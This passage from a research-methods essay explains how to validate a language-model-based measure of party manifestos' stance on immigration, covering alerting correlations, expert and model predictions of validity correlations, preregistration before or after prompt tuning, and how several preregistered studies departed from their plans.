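The cut-offs are conventions. *Validity, reliability, responsiveness and interpretability of the EFAS-DK PROM*, which tests a Danish questionnaire for foot and ankle patients, counts a correlation as strong from 0.60 and validity as moderate if half the hypotheses are confirmed. Reviewers who apply the rule to published studies write their hypotheses after the correlations have been published, so the rule protects against hindsight only if the reviewers have not read the results.

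### One number for the whole pattern

Westen and Rosenthal proposed the alerting correlation, an index of how well a set of predictions fits the results. To compute it, the researcher lists the correlations she predicts, converts the observed correlations to Fisher's z, and correlates the two lists.

Suppose she has four criteria for the manifestos:

| Criterion | Predicted | Observed | Observed, as Fisher's z |
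|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' immigration placements | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.693 |
| Members' votes for stricter asylum bills | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.485 |
| Experts' placements on economic policy | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.255 |
| Length of the manifesto | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.100 |

The predictions average 0.35 and differ from that average by 0.35, 0.15, −0.15 and −0.35. The observed z values average 0.383 and differ from it by 0.310, 0.101, −0.128 and −0.283. The products of the paired differences sum to 0.2419. Dividing that by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, √(0.2900 × 0.2027) = 0.2425, gives a correlation of about 0.998.

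The index reflects only the pattern of the correlations, not their size, so this near-perfect value is weaker confirmation than it looks. If the observed correlations had been a tenth as large (0.06, 0.045, 0.025 and 0.01), the index would be slightly higher, at 0.9997, even though the measure would be related to almost nothing. The index would also be about 0.997 if the four correlations had been 0.78, 0.68, 0.54 and 0.42, although the last figure would mean that the scores depend heavily on the length of the manifesto.

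Westen and Rosenthal address the first problem with a second measure, the contrast correlation, which also depends on the size of the correlations, the sample size and the correlations among the criteria. If the four criteria correlate at 0.3 with one another and she has 40 parties, the contrast correlation is about 0.48 for the results in the table and 0.05 for the results a tenth as large. The second problem barely changes it, since it is still 0.45 when every correlation is too high.

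In Westen and Rosenthal's own data, the index was high even though some predictions were far from the results. They asked 266 clinicians to describe an adolescent patient, and correlated a new measure of histrionic personality (dramatic and attention-seeking) with counts of the symptoms of ten recognised personality disorders. They had predicted correlations of −0.50 with the avoidant, schizoid and schizotypal counts. The observed correlations were −0.07, −0.13 and −0.04, all close to zero, yet the index was 0.96. Westen and Rosenthal say that neither of their numbers measures how far the predictions were from the results in absolute terms, and that psychologists can seldom predict so precisely.

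The index is also unstable when there are few criteria. If a researcher tested a measure that was pure noise on four criteria unrelated to one another, the index would be equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so it would exceed 0.80 one time in ten. The index can also be high when the predictions are correct but count against the measure. Westen and Rosenthal imagine a researcher who correctly predicts that her measure will correlate 0.2 with another measure of the same trait and 0.6 with a measure of an unrelated trait that uses the same method. Her index would be high, but she would have shown that the method matters more than the trait.

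The index is therefore useful for summarizing a long list of criteria, but it is a poor test on its own. A researcher with four or five criteria should predict a range for the correlation with each one.

### Where the predicted numbers come from

Few researchers make such predictions. Austin et al. (2025) write in *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence to Advance Hypothesis-Driven Scale Validation* that developers of psychological scales usually compute the correlations first and then declare that they fit expectations nobody wrote down. They describe a better example, in which a questionnaire about truthful communication was validated against 32 criteria. Experts predicted correlations of 0.58 with an honesty scale, 0.10 with openness to new experience and −0.48 with a scale of "pervasive bullshitting". The observed correlations were 0.61, 0.00 and −0.45.

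Austin et al. collected expert predictions for nine scales, all about moral character, and compared them with the data. For each scale, five or six people with relevant expertise predicted its correlations with 21 to 32 criteria. Individual predictions could vary widely, and for one pair of scales they ranged from 0.35 to 0.90, while the observed correlation was 0.71. The averaged predictions did well, even for the scale on moral purity, where the experts agreed least. They missed the observed value by 0.08 to 0.23, depending on the scale. A range much narrower than 0.1 on either side would therefore require a theory to predict more accurately than these experts did.

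Austin et al. also asked two language models, ChatGPT 4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to make the same predictions. The models ranked the criteria about as well as the experts did on eight of the nine scales. On truthful communication, ChatGPT's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the observed correlations but differed from them by 0.19 on average, twice the experts' error. This is another case where the predicted pattern was good but the sizes were wrong. When asked to suggest criteria, ChatGPT gave 32 suggestions, of which 8 had faults, and two of the suggested scales did not seem to exist.

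Austin et al. think the models are unlikely to have memorised the published correlations, because the models also did fairly well on a patience scale with unpublished results. But patience was the only scale on which both models ranked the criteria significantly worse than the experts did. Austin et al. suggest that research may cover patience less well. One unpublished scale cannot settle the question, and for a criterion as public as the Chapel Hill survey, a model could easily be recalling the correlations instead of predicting them.

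The experts' own 0.53 correlation between immigration and EU positions is a better source for some of the researcher's expected correlations, because it does not depend on her prompt. If she expects her scores to correlate at 0.75 with the immigration placements, multiplying 0.75 by 0.53 as before gives an expected correlation of about 0.40 with the EU placements.

She also has to allow for chance. Suppose she predicts a correlation between 0.30 and 0.50, COSMIN's range for related constructs, and the true correlation is 0.40. With 40 parties, the observed correlation will fall outside that range about 47% of the time, so her prediction will appear to fail even though it is correct. With 400 parties, this will happen about 2% of the time.

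### Registering before or after the tuning

Researchers who use a language model have to decide when to preregister. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, offer political and social scientists two options. Researchers can finish the validation, file a preregistration that reports how they chose the model, settings and prompt and how well these did, and then start the main study. Or they can preregister a standard that the model has to meet, before they know the prompt or even the model, and show in the final paper that the version they used meets it. Argyle and colleagues consider the two equally workable, but think the first suits short, self-contained uses and the second suits long projects, in which models may change along the way.

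These options may be enough for the main study, but each has a gap as evidence that the measure is valid. The first fixes the prompt before the main study, but the registration comes after the validation and so can't strengthen it. The researcher could register her prompt today, with its correlation of 0.81, and that would still be the best correlation from however many versions she tried. Argyle and colleagues do ask researchers to summarise the other prompts and models they explored, which lets a reader discount the figure.

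The second option fixes the standard in advance but doesn't specify which data the model must meet it on. Suppose she registers a standard of 0.50 on her 40 parties, and every prompt she can think of has a true correlation of 0.30. A single prompt will reach 0.50 by chance about 7% of the time. If she tries 20 prompts with independent errors, at least one will reach it about 78% of the time, and if she keeps trying, one eventually will. Even with errors correlated at 0.9, 20 tries raise the chance to about 18%. She would have kept to her registered standard, but the test would only determine when she stopped tuning. If she tunes on the 40 parties and then applies the standard once to parties she has not used, the chance returns to about 7% with 40 new parties, and is lower with more.

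*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) closes both gaps with a form that the researcher completes in two stages. Before training any model, she records the question, the outcome, and how she will build the test set, handle missing data and measure success. She then trains and adjusts as much as she likes. Before opening the test set, she records the finished model, whether she has ever had access to the test data, and any changes to her first answers.

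Hofman and colleagues show why the first step is needed, using the example of predicting how often people will share a social media post. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten shares can be right almost 100% of the time, because few posts get that many. A model that predicts the number of shares explains about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tries both can publish the first as a success without misusing the test set.

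They watched six doctoral students use the form in 90-minute sessions, where the task was to predict depression among teenagers from survey answers. Beforehand, the students received the data with the outcome columns shuffled, so they could learn what the answers looked like without learning what predicted depression. The researcher could prepare the same way by having a colleague shuffle the experts' placements among the parties.

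Several students found it hard to commit to a plan. One wanted to register two ways of framing the problem, and others could not decide how to fill in missing answers. One student came to prefer a different method of filling them in from the one registered, but kept to the plan because of the form. Five of the six saw benefits in preregistration. Yet when Hofman and colleagues asked what they would do if the test result were disappointing, half described steps such as changing the settings and testing again, which would have spoiled the result unless they reported it. They had already had preregistration explained to them and spent a session practising it. A sample of six students from one university is weak evidence of how common this habit is, but filling in the form evidently did not eliminate it.

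### A preregistration for the manifestos

The researcher has already tuned her prompt on 40 parties, but she can still register predictions for the 239 parties in the survey whose manifestos she has never scored.

- The claim. The scores show how hostile the text of a manifesto is to immigration, and she will use them to compare parties of all kinds, including parties outside the nationalist right.
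- What she has seen. She developed the prompt on 40 named parties, tried a stated number of versions, and ended with a correlation of 0.81. She has used the survey's other placements only to calculate the 0.53.
- The frozen model. She deposits the full prompt, the dated version of the language model, its settings, the number of runs per manifesto, and the code that prepares the text and reads the replies. If the company withdraws that version before she has finished, she files a new registration instead of switching quietly.
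- The sample. She draws 120 parties at random from countries outside the first 40, using a published procedure, and will not add more after seeing results.
- Missing data. A manifesto with fewer than three sentences on immigration gets no score. If the model returns an unusable reply, she runs it once more and then counts it as missing. She leaves out coalitions that the experts did not rate as one party. If more than 12 parties drop out, she will report the test as inconclusive.
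- The statistic. She will use the linear correlation throughout.

To specify the frozen model for a measure built on word embeddings, the researcher has to name the embedding model, the internal layers she takes the numbers from, how she combines them, the algorithm that turns them into scores, and the random seed.

The expected correlations are easier to judge when a sound measure is compared with a rival, the prompt described earlier that recognises only nationalist parties and gives all the others the same score. Bombel, Mihura and Meyer similarly use the same 15 criteria to test two competing accounts of what an inkblot score measures, in *An Examination of the Construct Validity of the Rorschach Mutuality of Autonomy Scale*. The table assumes that 24 of the 120 parties belong to the nationalist right, that voting records exist for 48 of the others, and that the rival correlates at 0.39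 with the EU placements.

| Criterion | Expected | Range that counts as a pass | Chance that a sound measure passes | Chance that the rival passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' immigration placements, all parties | 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.90 | 98% | 95% |
| The same, outside the nationalist right | 0.60 | 0.40 or more | over 99% | almost 0% |
| Experts' placements on opposition to the EU | 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.55 | 97% | 98% |
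| Votes for stricter asylum bills, outside the nationalist right | 0.35 | 0.10 or more | 96% | 25% |
| Length of the manifesto | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 | 97% | 97% |

The first range has an upper limit for the reason Cronbach and Meehl give. The experts judge what parties do as well as what they write, so a correlation above 0.90 would suggest that the model is reproducing the survey scores. The list includes voting records because three of the other four criteria come from one group of experts, and tuning may have fitted the prompt to that group's habits.

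The last entry is the criterion for failure. COSMIN's 75% rule would require four passes out of five, and the rival would meet that standard about 22% of the time. Without the voting records, the rule would require three out of four, and the rival would pass about 90% of the time. Counting passes gives easy and revealing predictions equal weight. A better rule here is to fail the measure if it misses the second range or any two of the other four. If the five results were independent, a sound measure would pass about 99% of the time with 120 parties, and the rival would almost never pass. With 40 parties, the sound measure would pass about 79% of the time.

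She should also say what she will do if the measure fails. If it misses the second range, she will not use it to compare parties outside the nationalist right. She may revise the prompt, but the 120 parties then become development data, and she will need to test the revised prompt on some of the remaining 119.

### Ranges that any measure would meet

A registered prediction provides no evidence of validity if every measure would satisfy it. A correlation within the registered range multiplies the odds of the sound measure against this rival by the ratio of the table's two right-hand columns, as in the earlier calculation about a single check. That ratio is nearly 4 for the votes but about 1.03 for the correlation with the experts across all parties, the one that published studies usually report. COSMIN's generic prediction of a correlation of at least 0.50 for similar constructs would distinguish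 them no better here, because the rival is almost certain to meet it.

Narrow ranges don't help if the sample is small, because a valid measure will often miss them by chance. The researcher can calculate both columns before she preregisters. If no range separates the measure from its most plausible rival, she needs more parties or a different criterion.

### What she may already have seen

The Chapel Hill placements and most manifestos are online, so a time stamp can't show that she filed her predictions before running the prompt on the 120 parties. Gallitto and colleagues avoid this problem by collecting their test data after depositing their registered models. She could do the same only by waiting for new elections and a new wave of the survey.

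Hofman and colleagues therefore see preregistration as an aid to honest researchers. Jessica Hullman, one of the study's authors, calls preregistration "still an honor system" in her essay about the study, *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, and warns against treating registration alone as a mark of good science. Hofman and colleagues add that the researchers who register may be the ones who were already careful.

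Even an honest researcher may know more than she realises, and she probably knows which of the 120 parties are nationalist and roughly where the experts put them. That knowledge can't change a frozen prompt, but it does affect her predictions, since she can set comfortable ranges for criteria she already understands. The entry on what she has seen is therefore as important as the predictions. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026), a study of speech transcription, discloses what the pilot work had revealed and freezes the analysis code with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the file. It also checks afterwards that the computer carried out the planned manipulation. This check would be worth copying, since a text model can cut off a long manifesto without warning.

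### Departures from the plan

Preregistration is still uncommon in research on language processing, according to *TypedCSIP* (2026), which preregistered its decision rule and sample size and committed to not extending the sample. Several recent preregistered studies of language models show how plans change.

*IatroBench* (2026) tested whether models withhold medical information. Its registration excluded empty replies and averaged the scores for each scenario, but the published analysis scored GPT-5.2's empty replies at 4 and used individual responses. Under the registered rule, five of the six models met the first hypothesis and GPT-5.2 did not (p = 0.08). The treatment of empty replies decided whether GPT-5.2 passed. The study also used pilot data that the registration had excluded, and added a general instruction to the prompts. An appendix reports these changes and compares the registered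 tests with the actual ones.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) replaced the registered language model with another because of cost and coverage, and later added two stricter prompts. It defends the change of model with tests comparing several models on the same task. For a text measure, such a change would create a new version of the measure, and the old validation would not automatically apply to it.

*Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) has a much stricter rule. After the freeze, a change is allowed only if it doesn't alter the exact requests, their order, or how the replies are read and scored, and even then it needs a written note and a trial run. Any other change needs a new registration. The study still reports two exceptions, one of which waived a rule that had stopped a run.

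The researchers in these studies disclosed their departures from the plan, so the studies can't show how often researchers depart from a plan without saying so. Finding that out requires comparing papers with their plans, and *RegCheck* (2026) describes a tool that helps readers do this. A departure need not ruin a study. If the researcher reports the results under both the registered rule and the new one, readers can see how much depends on the change.

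### When a prediction fails

Cronbach and Meehl list three possible explanations for a failed prediction: the test does not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is mistaken, or the study was a poor test of the prediction. The more the theory has been confirmed elsewhere, the more reason there is to suspect the test.

Suppose her scores correlate at 0.60 with the EU placements, above the range she registered. The prompt may be picking up general nationalism, or the two issues may be more closely linked in the countries she drew than across all the parties in the survey, where the correlation of 0.53 she based her prediction on was calculated. She can check the second explanation without the model, because the experts placed the same 120 parties on both issues. If their placements correlate at 0.80 in her sample, a sound measure would correlate at about 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60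 with the EU placements, as hers does. She could have avoided the confusion by defining the registered range relative to the correlation between the experts' placements in the test sample, whatever it turned out to be.

Other failures are harder to explain. If the scores are unrelated to votes on asylum bills, parties may write one thing and vote another, perhaps because their coalition partners insist. A researcher who trusted her measure could reasonably pursue this as a finding about parties, but she would be tempted to do the same if the measure were bad. Cronbach and Meehl leave it to her judgement whether to revise the test or the theory, as a bet on which will be more productive. In either case, they require the new version to predict something in data she has not yet seen. Until it does, other researchers have no reason to use the measure.
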